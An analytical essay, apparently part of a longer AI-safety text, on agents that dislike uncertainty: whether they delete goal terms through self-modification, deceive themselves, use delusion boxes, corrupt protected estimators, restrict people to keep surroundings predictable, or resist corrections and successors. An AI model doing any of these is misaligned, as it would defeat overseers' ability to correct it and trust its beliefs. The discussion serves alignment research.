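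An agent can't always remove a desire without giving up something it cares about. *Hidden Desires* takes an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, in which Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the last tests, or she can take a pill that permanently replaces this desire with a desire to be a pilot on Earth. *Hidden Desires* assumes for simplicity that she doesn't already have the desire to be a pilot on Earth. The pill would give her a desire that she already fulfils, but she would not go into space. If she cares about going into space, she has the same reason to refuse the pill as the agent that minds uncertainty itself.

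### Why the theorem does not settle it

The agent choosing a successor is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, yet in two of the three cases it deletes part of its utility function. An assumption of their theorem explains why.

Let $\check h$ be a history $h$ with every record of self-modification removed, so that only outward actions and observations remain. Everitt and colleagues call a function $f$ *modification-independent* if

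$$\check h = \check h' \quad\text{implies}\quad f(h) = f(h').$$

They assume that the agent's beliefs and all its possible utility functions have this property. They could have made the utility function penalize every self-modification, but this would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code. Their theorem shows that no penalty is needed. They call the assumption about beliefs mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that its self-modifications do not affect what it observes.

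A felt alarm violates the assumption because the same outward history can have different values depending on whether the successor kept the term. Suppose the successor declines the promise, waits a day, tosses the coin and wins 24. To an agent that minds the feeling, this history is worth 16.8 if the successor kept the term and 24 if it lacks the term. The proof also relies on there being an optimal policy that never modifies anything, and here there is none. Deleting the term is worth 12, while the best the agent can do without deleting it is 10, even if it is resolute and needs no promise.

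An agent that minds uncertainty itself comes closer to meeting the assumption, because deleting the term does not remove the 7.2. But its uncertainty at date 1 is about its own later choice, which another edit could change. A successor might be certain throughout date 1 that it will take the 10, then become a program that tosses the coin overnight. Its outward history could match that of a successor that always expected to toss, even though only the one expecting to toss faced a variance of 144 while it waited. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover this agent either, even though the agent refuses the deletion.

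A utility term can depend on beliefs and still fit the theorem. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention knowledge-seeking agents, whose utility is one minus the probability they assigned to the history that occurred. In their model, all versions of the agent share the same beliefs, so rewriting the utility function does not change this number. The same holds for an agent that dislikes not knowing how a covered coin has landed, if it minds the ignorance itself rather than any discomfort. Its ignorance depends on what it has observed, which deleting the dislike would not change. The theorem therefore applies, and the agent has no reason to delete its dislike.

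*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states the assumption as a condition that the utility function must not itself endorse modification. According to the review, this condition is especially likely to fail when an agent learns its utility function. This is a particular problem for uncertainty terms because, in most human choices, the same person faces the uncertainty and feels bad about it. An agent that learned its dislike of uncertainty from those choices would have little evidence about whether to mind the uncertainty or the bad feeling.

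Older versions of the argument leave the same gap. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a result consistent with Jürgen Schmidhuber's conclusion about the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the present one. An agent that dislikes feeling alarm would need to prove only that the change raises its utility from 9 to 12.

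*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges goal-content integrity more generally. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. In this example, buying the promise at date 1 would be a means of avoiding uncertainty, but a successor without the term no longer has that end. The argument does not apply to an agent that minds uncertainty itself, because that agent chooses at date 0, when it still has the term and keeping it is the better means by 9 to 4.8. The argument is more convincing for a goal that fades without anyone deciding to drop it.

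### Anxiety that helps the agent prepare

In the delayed gamble, the agent's anxiety has no use, and the agent can only pay to end it. But anxiety is often useful, and when it is, even an agent that minds only the feeling may have a reason to keep it.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why the body's defences often respond when there is no danger. Anxiety, pain and coughing do little harm compared with an unanswered danger, so a well-regulated system will produce many false alarms. For example, a warning sign might mean real danger in one case out of 20. If the danger would do 100 units of harm, a precaution that prevents it does 1, and the anxiety that prompts the precaution does another 2, then responding does 3 units of harm each time and ignoring the sign does 5 on average. The anxiety is therefore worth having even though 19 alarms in 20 are false.

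Taking the precaution calmly would reduce the loss to 1. A calm successor that always calculated correctly would take it, so the agent could safely delete its anxiety. But a calm successor may miss some signs. If it takes the precaution with probability $x$, its average loss is $5-4x$, so deleting the anxiety reduces the average loss only if $x > 1/2$.

Evidence from people suggests that forgetting is a real risk. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites studies in which people with a low tendency to anxiety survived less well over the long term than people in the middle of the range, partly because they had more accidents in early adulthood. But 5 to 10 per cent of people have pathological anxiety in any given year, and many of their alarms presumably prompt nothing useful. *Evolutionary psychiatry* concludes that doctors can usually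 safely block a defensive response, because most alarms are false, but not when the patient faces a real threat.

Deleting the anxiety is therefore comparable to curing a headache only if the headache was not a symptom of something else. The agent's anxiety about the delayed gamble meets this condition, because the agent is glad to take the gamble once the waiting is over.

### Concerns the agent does not endorse

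People also have concerns that they would rather not have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants to take the drug but would rather not want to. Someone who fears flying but knows how safe it is may feel the same way about the fear.

*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that preferences about preferences matter only to actions aimed at changing or maintaining one's ordinary preferences. If this is right, an agent that disapproves of its own anxiety but is still anxious at date 1 should buy the promise then, just as a nervous flyer may sensibly take the train. The agent's disapproval matters at date 0, when it chooses a successor.

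An agent that endorses only part of its weight on variance may judge successors by that part alone. It would then prefer to delete its anxiety if the endorsed part were less than about 42 per cent of the full weight, even if it minds uncertainty itself. At about 42 per cent, the endorsed part subtracts only 3 from the value of the toss, so the toss is worth 9, the same as the successor that buys the promise.

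An agent that only maximises one utility function cannot have an anxiety that it doesn't endorse. It ranks possible successors using the same function that contains the anxiety, and that function already includes any dislike of being anxious. An agent can have an unendorsed concern only if something influences its actions without influencing how it judges the results.

Designers sometimes make an agent try actions at random so that it doesn't settle on a false picture of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that this exploration typically lowers expected utility as the agent calculates it, so an agent that foresees the effects of its changes may modify itself to stop exploring. A designer who builds in caution as a habit, rather than as part of the utility function, should expect the agent to remove it for the same reason.

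Such a change may do harm that the agent leaves out of its calculation. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports Wang and colleagues' finding that modifications that improve expected performance can also damage the conditions an agent needs for later learning. A successor that no longer minded being ignorant might look better by the agent's own estimate but be slower to discover that the estimate was wrong.

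### Agents that misjudge the change

The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that falls short of this by a small amount. It may choose any policy whose expected discounted utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that after it has been able to modify itself for some time, its expected loss at step $t$ can be as large as

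$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. Seen from the start, a loss $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent can therefore accept a change that will do great damage, as long as the damage is far enough away to look smaller than $\varepsilon$.

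With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10 from any step onwards. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches the full 10 after 66. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. The loss matters a great deal to designers who added the discount only to make the calculation manageable, but less to someone who really does care 10 per cent less about each further step.

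Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in their model. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 with the same discount factor, and this limit does not grow with time. The agent keeps optimising the slightly wrong utility function and has no reason to change it. Losses from errors about the environment or the discount factor also have limits that stay constant over time.

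These results also assume modification independence, so they do not directly cover a felt alarm. But small errors can gradually reduce an uncertainty term even without discounting, because each successor judges the next change by its own weight. Suppose an agent dislikes uncertainty itself and ignores losses below 0.03. It first lowers its successor's weight on variance from 0.05 to 0.021. The successor would still buy the promise, so the change loses nothing in this gamble. That successor then considers a weight of 0.020, at which the next version would toss the coin. By the successor's own standard, the toss is worth 8.976 instead of 9, a loss of 0.024 that it ignores, but by the original standard the loss is 4.2.

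A perfect optimiser would not take the second step, and an original agent that foresaw the second step would not take the first. The example depends on the weight passing a threshold at which behaviour changes, and small edits are easiest to misjudge at such a threshold.

### Changing goals to win trust

Even an agent that judges perfectly may change its goals because of how others will treat it. Omohundro's exception for deterrent threats is one such case, and Miller and colleagues extend it to promises, bargaining and blackmail. They think an agent will usually want to change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its old function, it cares how others behave towards it, and those others can observe at least part of the function.

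In these cases, the agent may do worse if it keeps its old goals and simply behaves as if it had the new ones, because other agents respond to the goals themselves. When two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that visibly could not bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. An agent that only claimed to feel this way would be less convincing, because both would know that it would rather accept $50 than nothing.

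An anxious agent can be a target for the same reason, like the agent that held a sure 10 and paid a trader 5 not to offer it the toss. The trader would lose 2 on average if it made the offer, so it gains only from agents that pay to avoid the offer. If the agent visibly deletes its anxiety, the trader has no reason to approach it. The successor then keeps the 10 and faces no uncertainty. Even an agent that minds uncertainty itself values that outcome at 10, compared with 5 if it pays the trader.

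But after deletion, the successor tosses the coin each time it faces the delayed gamble with a promise on sale for 1, and the original agent counts each toss as a loss of 4.2. Deletion still yields a net gain of 0.8 if there is one later gamble, but a net loss of 3.4 if there are two. The agent would therefore like the anxiety to return once the trader has gone.

The agent could hide a mechanism in its successor that restores the anxiety term. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for such tricks, which makes a visible change of goals less persuasive. The successor also has a reason to look for them, because it values tossing the coin at 12 and would lose 3 in every gamble if its anxiety returned.

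They also describe how a series of reasonable changes can end badly. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of all paperclips, so both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule, when it first changed its goal, that any later change must also look good by its original goal, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

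The need for trust can also lead an agent to keep anxiety that it would like to lose. Suppose the agent dislikes only the feeling of anxiety, and a partner will share a profitable venture with it only if the partner can see that the agent's successor dislikes risk. In the delayed gamble, deleting the anxiety term is worth 3 more than keeping it. The agent therefore keeps the term if its share of the venture is worth more than 3.

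## Changing beliefs instead of goals

An agent that dislikes uncertainty can refuse information, as some patients do, or delete the dislike. It can also keep the dislike and satisfy it by becoming certain of something without good reason. Suppose that before date 1, the agent in the delayed gamble convinces itself that the coin will pay 24. It then sees no variance in its payoff, so it has a calm day. At date 2 it tosses the coin and wins half the time, so its prospects are really worth 12 instead of 4.8. The naive agent also got 12, but by being wrong about its own choice, while this agent is wrong only about the coin.

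The false belief does no harm here because tossing is the better choice at date 2 anyway. But if someone sold tickets for further tosses, the agent would pay up to 24 for each and win only 12 on average.

### Why a small distortion pays

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) ask which beliefs would make a person's life go best. In their theory, people enjoy or suffer their expectations as well as the events themselves. They always choose the act that is best according to their beliefs, so they can't hold a rosy belief for comfort and use an accurate one for decisions. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that give a person the highest average well-being over time, calculated with the true probabilities.

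These beliefs usually differ from the truth. To see why, let $p$ be the true probability of some event, $q$ the probability the agent believes, and $a(q)$ the best act according to $q$. Acting on $q$ has a true expected utility of

$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_p[u(a(q), s)].$$

1. When the probability is $p$, no act does better than $a(p)$. So $V$ is highest at $q = p$.
2. If $V$ is smooth, its slope at that point is zero. Moving the belief a small distance $d$ from the truth therefore lowers $V$ by only about $c\,d^2$, for some positive $c$.
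3. The agent's feelings while it waits also depend on $q$, and in general their slope at the truth is not zero. If it is $k$ in the pleasant direction, the distortion improves the agent's feelings by about $k\,d$.
4. The net gain is $k\,d - c\,d^2$. It is positive for small enough $d$, and highest at $d = k/2c$, where it equals $k^2/4c$.

Suppose a farmer faces a 40 per cent chance of frost and must decide what share of a crop to cover. The whole crop needs covering if there is a frost, and none of it does otherwise. The farmer's loss is 10 times the square of the difference between the share covered and the share that needed covering. The best share to cover then equals the believed probability of frost, and a belief that is wrong by $d$ adds $10d^2$ to the average loss. Suppose that dread adds a further loss of 2 times the believed probability. Believing 39 per cent reduces the loss from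 dread by 0.02 and adds 0.001 through worse decisions. The best belief is 30 per cent, which reduces the loss from dread by 0.2 and adds 0.1 through worse decisions. At 20 per cent, the farmer is no better off than with the true probability.

If mistakes were five times as harmful, the best distortion would shrink from 10 percentage points to 2. Brunnermeier and Parker similarly expect people to be more accurate when they have more to lose, and mention that weather forecasters and people who set gambling odds make very accurate predictions.

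Their main example is an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the investor starts with accurate beliefs, shifting a little probability from a bad return to a good one immediately makes the future look better, and the small change in the portfolio that follows does almost no harm. The investor therefore takes a bolder position than someone with accurate beliefs would, and may even buy an asset that loses money on average if it offers a small chance of a large win. But the investor never becomes certain of winning, because certainty would lead to staking everything.

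The proof doesn't apply in the same way when the agent picks from a few separate options. In the delayed gamble, the agent tosses at date 2 if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 42 per cent, so any belief above that figure leads to the same choice and carries no penalty.

Disliking uncertainty distorts beliefs differently from dreading a bad outcome. Suppose the farmer minds not knowing, and loses $8q(1-q)$ instead of $2q$. If the true probability of frost is 40 per cent, lowering the belief by $d$ has a net gain of $1.6d - 2d^2$, which is highest when $d$ is 0.4, so the farmer does best to be certain that there will be no frost. If the true probability is 60 per cent, the farmer does best to be certain that there will be one. This makes the farmer overconfident rather than optimistic. At even odds, the slope of $q(1-q)$ is zero, so there is no first-order gain. A distortion of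 $d$ then saves $8d^2$ but loses $10d^2$, and the farmer does best to keep the true belief.

### Disappointment as a limit

Expecting a good result makes a bad one more painful. Gollier and Muermann (2006) account for this in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*. One of them was training for a marathon, and could spend three months happily expecting success at the risk of disappointment, or spend them gloomy and perhaps be pleasantly surprised on the day.

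In their model, the agent's beliefs determine an anticipated payoff, the sure amount that it considers as good as its gamble. A higher anticipated payoff is pleasant beforehand but lowers the agent's utility from the payoff it then receives. In one version, a fixed fraction of the anticipated payoff is subtracted from the actual payoff, and the final utility is a function of the difference. Suppose the function is the logarithm, the fraction is one half, and the payoff is equally likely to be 16 or 8. If anticipation and the result have equal weight, the agent is best off believing that the chance of getting 16 is about 35 per cent. If anticipation has twice the weight of the result, the best belief is about 72 per cent.

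Gollier and Muermann prove more generally that stronger anticipatory feelings never lower the best anticipated payoff, and that a worse gamble never raises it. Brunnermeier and Parker's investors are always optimistic about their own portfolios. Gollier and Muermann object that this optimism doesn't fit the many households that own no shares. In the investment versions of their own model, agents take less risk than standard theory predicts.

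Disappointment can even make false pessimism the better choice in the delayed gamble. Suppose the agent loses $m$ for each unit by which the result falls short of what it expected. An agent that is sure the coin will pay 24 loses $12m$ on average, so its prospects are worth $12 - 12m$. An agent that is sure the coin will pay nothing takes the sure 10 after a calm day and gets exactly what it expected. The pessimistic agent does better whenever $m$ is above one sixth. Its false belief has the same effect as a promise that binds it to the 10, but it doesn't have to act against its preferences at date 2.

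### Believing what one has chosen to believe

An agent that remembers adopting a belief to have a calm day knows that the belief is no evidence about the coin. If the farmer believes the chance of frost is 30 per cent, but knows that they habitually subtract 10 points for comfort, they can add the points back and worry about 40 per cent again. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore assume that the process is subconscious and that people don't realise their beliefs may be biased. They acknowledge that someone who knew their beliefs came from such a process might question those beliefs.

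They suggest that people could manage this through memory or attention. People who remember good outcomes better than bad ones will think good outcomes more likely. People may also start with a hopeful view, such as that a paper will be easy to write, and then decide how hard to examine it. This fits experiments in which people report especially optimistic probabilities when nothing depends on their answers.

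An agent can gain from selective memory or attention only if it fails to account fully for the selection. If a Bayesian knows that it stops looking for evidence after the first good news, it allows for this when it interprets the news. Its expected belief after the search then equals its belief before the search, whatever search rule it uses.

An artificial agent could avoid the problem by modifying itself, writing the belief into its successor without leaving a record of the change. But a successor that is certain about a fair coin without evidence, and knows its predecessor disliked uncertainty, can guess what happened. To prevent this, the agent would also have to damage the successor's understanding of coins or of its own origins, which would lead to mistakes in other decisions. Self-modification therefore makes the false belief possible, but may also make $c$ much larger.

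### The delusion box

An artificial agent could also leave its beliefs alone and falsify its observations. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies this possibility with an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, which sits between an agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent can program the box to replace its sensor readings with any others it chooses.

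Ring and Orseau argue that three of their four idealised agents would use the delusion box. An agent that receives its reward as part of its observations uses the box to set that reward to the maximum of 1. If it could earn an average of 0.6 without the box, it will do this once it is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists. An agent that aims to observe a particular sequence programs the box to show that sequence. An agent that gets 1 for each correct prediction of its next observation makes the box produce something easy to predict. This last agent is the most similar to one that dislikes uncertainty.

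Their fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids using the box constantly, because it can learn nothing more about the outside world from the output of its own program.

An agent that dislikes uncertainty about a fact behaves differently from one that wants predictable observations. For example, the agent described earlier loses 10 times the entropy of its belief about a covered coin. If it makes its camera show heads, it knows that it faked the image, so it still gives heads a probability of one half and still loses 6.9. Falsifying the camera doesn't help this agent as long as its beliefs take account of what it has done, so it would have to change the belief directly.

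### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy for the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of its surroundings from its actions and observations, and its utility depends on the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner judges from an internal model that the dogs are happy, and has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate.

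In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next setting, and it can overwrite its sensor. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. The method relies on the agent learning an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that an agent with a badly inaccurate model, such as one that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, has more serious problems than delusion.

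The agents in Hibbard's examples all have goals about their surroundings. Their beliefs serve only as weights in an average over possible states of the world, and sharper beliefs are valuable because they lead to better actions. An uncertainty term rewards the sharpness of the beliefs themselves, so the argument for leaving the sensor alone no longer holds. If an agent whose model includes itself edits its beliefs to be certain that the covered coin shows heads, the model will correctly represent the agent's entropy as zero. The utility function rewards this certainty even if the agent is wrong about the coin, so a more accurate model of the world does not remove the incentive.

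The designer could instead compare the agent's working belief $q$ with a separate estimate $r$ that the agent can't alter. The penalty would be 10 times

$$-\sum_i r_i \ln q_i.$$

For any given $r$, this penalty is lowest when $q = r$, where it equals the entropy of $r$. The agent therefore still has a reason to look under the cover, because looking would make both $q$ and $r$ certain. But fooling itself no longer helps. If $r$ gives heads a probability of one half, an honest agent loses 6.9, while an agent that believes in heads with 90 per cent confidence loses 12.0. If the penalty were based only on the entropy of its own belief, the second agent would have lost only 3.3. The slope of the penalty at $q = r$ is zero, so a small self-deception brings no first-order gain in feeling to offset the second-order loss in decisions.

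The estimate should be *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. But calibration is not enough. An estimator that gives every fair coin a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated, even if the agent has already looked at the coin. The agent would then lose about 23 for being 99 per cent sure of what it has seen. The estimator also has to receive the same evidence as the agent and interpret it equally well, which is difficult if the agent is more capable.

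The estimator also has to detect tampering. If it treats the camera as reliable, the agent can make the camera show heads, and both the estimate and the belief will become certain. The delusion box, which was useless against the agent's own beliefs, would then work through the estimator. The agent now has an incentive to corrupt the estimate and its sources of evidence instead of its own beliefs, which a designer may find easier to prevent.

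Whether the remedy is suitable also depends on what the agent dislikes. The remedy suits an agent whose designer wants it to reduce real uncertainty. But an agent that dislikes feeling alarmed will feel better whenever its working belief becomes more certain, regardless of what a protected estimate would show.

### Dull surroundings

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty honestly, by going somewhere little happens. This possibility is best known from an objection to the *free-energy principle*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, living things act to make their sensations less surprising, where surprise measures how improbable a sensation is under the creature's model of the world. Critics ask why animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

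*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston replies that how much sensations vary is different from how surprising they are given a model. A creature that expects light and activity will find a dark room surprising and leave, while animals that evolved in caves will stay. Thornton worries that the free-energy principle becomes true by definition if theorists can attribute any expectations they like to a creature, and that it predicts very stupid behavior if they can't.

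Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, renewed the objection in 2020. They argue that hunger alone would not make a creature that only avoids surprise leave a dark room, because it can easily predict that it will get hungrier and then die. If the creature leaves because it predicts that it doesn't stay in dark rooms, a similar prediction could explain anything it does. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some predictions about the body are innate and very confident, so they function as goals. But *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that one could equally say a creature seeks out the dark because it optimistically expects to be there.

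The dispute matters less for an agent with an explicit uncertainty term. An unshakeable prediction of a full stomach has much the same effect as a desire for food, and that prediction, rather than the dislike of surprise, makes the creature leave the room. In an agent that values $\mathbb{E}[x] - k\,A(q)$, the payoff $x$ explicitly plays that role. The sure 10 in the delayed gamble is comparable to the dark room, and the anxious agent plans to take it.

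Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period will explore now to be less surprised later. Whether it does depends on how safe the room is. Suppose exploring adds 2 units of surprise today, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance of a disturbance that adds 10 units unless the agent has learned to deal with it. Staying adds an average of 0.1 units a day, so after 20 days the agent can expect less total surprise if it explored. If nothing could ever disturb the room, exploring would never reduce the total.

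*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that, under the usual rule, would stay wherever it expected the least surprise. The paper proposes adjusting a parameter so that the agent instead chooses actions that should improve its model. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the problem to any state that gives an agent high internal reward. For example, a laundry robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes might dirty the clean ones so that it can keep washing.

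### Making the world predictable

An agent that wants predictability has to act if its surroundings keep changing on their own. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) trains agents to seek familiar states. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its continually updated model gave to the state it has just reached. Because the model changes with experience, the researchers include its parameters in the state the agent uses to choose actions. This keeps the planning problem consistent, much as including the whole distribution of wealth did for investors in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's work.

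With no other reward, the agents learned to play Tetris, where the board fills up unless the player clears it, and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent had to accept more surprise at first, because it could reach a safe room only by going through doors in unfamiliar places. Berseth and colleagues compare this to building a shelter, which is unfamiliar work but makes the weather matter less afterwards. They warn that in surroundings where nothing happens unless the agent acts, it may find a trivial way to keep things predictable, as in the dark room problem.

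Control is less benign when other people are the source of surprise. Agents trained in this way also learned to shoot the enemies in the video game Doom, which prevents disturbances. An agent that wanted predictable surroundings could have a similar reason to restrict what people do, even people who meant it no harm. It might also accept worse average results in exchange for control. The agent that dislikes variance, for instance, would rather have a fixed payment of 5 than a coin toss with a mean of 12.

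### Successors that are hard to foresee

The same preference could make an agent reject a more capable successor, because greater ability often makes an agent's actions harder to foresee, even when its results are easier to predict. For example, a beginner may be sure that a chess master will win without being able to name the master's next move. The claim about successors is an inference from the cases above, and Berseth and colleagues did not test it.

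Suppose an agent can hand over to one of two successors. The familiar one will earn 10 by a plan the agent knows. The more capable one will certainly earn 12, but by one of eight plans that seem equally likely. An agent that minds only uncertainty about the payoff picks the more capable successor. But if the agent also subtracts the entropy of its beliefs about the successor's actions, which is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for the more capable one, it values that successor at only 9.92 and chooses the familiar one.

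Uncertainty about the payoff can lead to the same decision. If the more capable successor will earn either 12 or 60 with equal probability, the mean is 36 and the variance is 576. An agent that subtracts 0.05 times the variance from the mean values this lottery at 7.2 and prefers the familiar 10, although the new successor would earn more in either case. An agent that minds only the anxiety of waiting need not refuse. If the successor can tell immediately which amount it will earn, it has a calm day, and the agent values handing over at 36. The agent then has a reason to refuse only if it must wait in suspense before the handover.

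People who oversee an AI system might welcome some such reluctance, since it would give them more time to examine a successor before it took over. But the system might also resist a correction they wanted if the correction made its future behaviour harder for it to predict. The agent could also easily remove its reluctance by deceiving itself. In the example with eight plans, suppose the agent became 90 per cent confident in one of them for no good reason and divided the remaining probability equally among the other seven. The entropy would fall to 0.52 and the value of the more capable successor would rise to 11.48. The agent would then accept the successor without knowing any more about what it would do.
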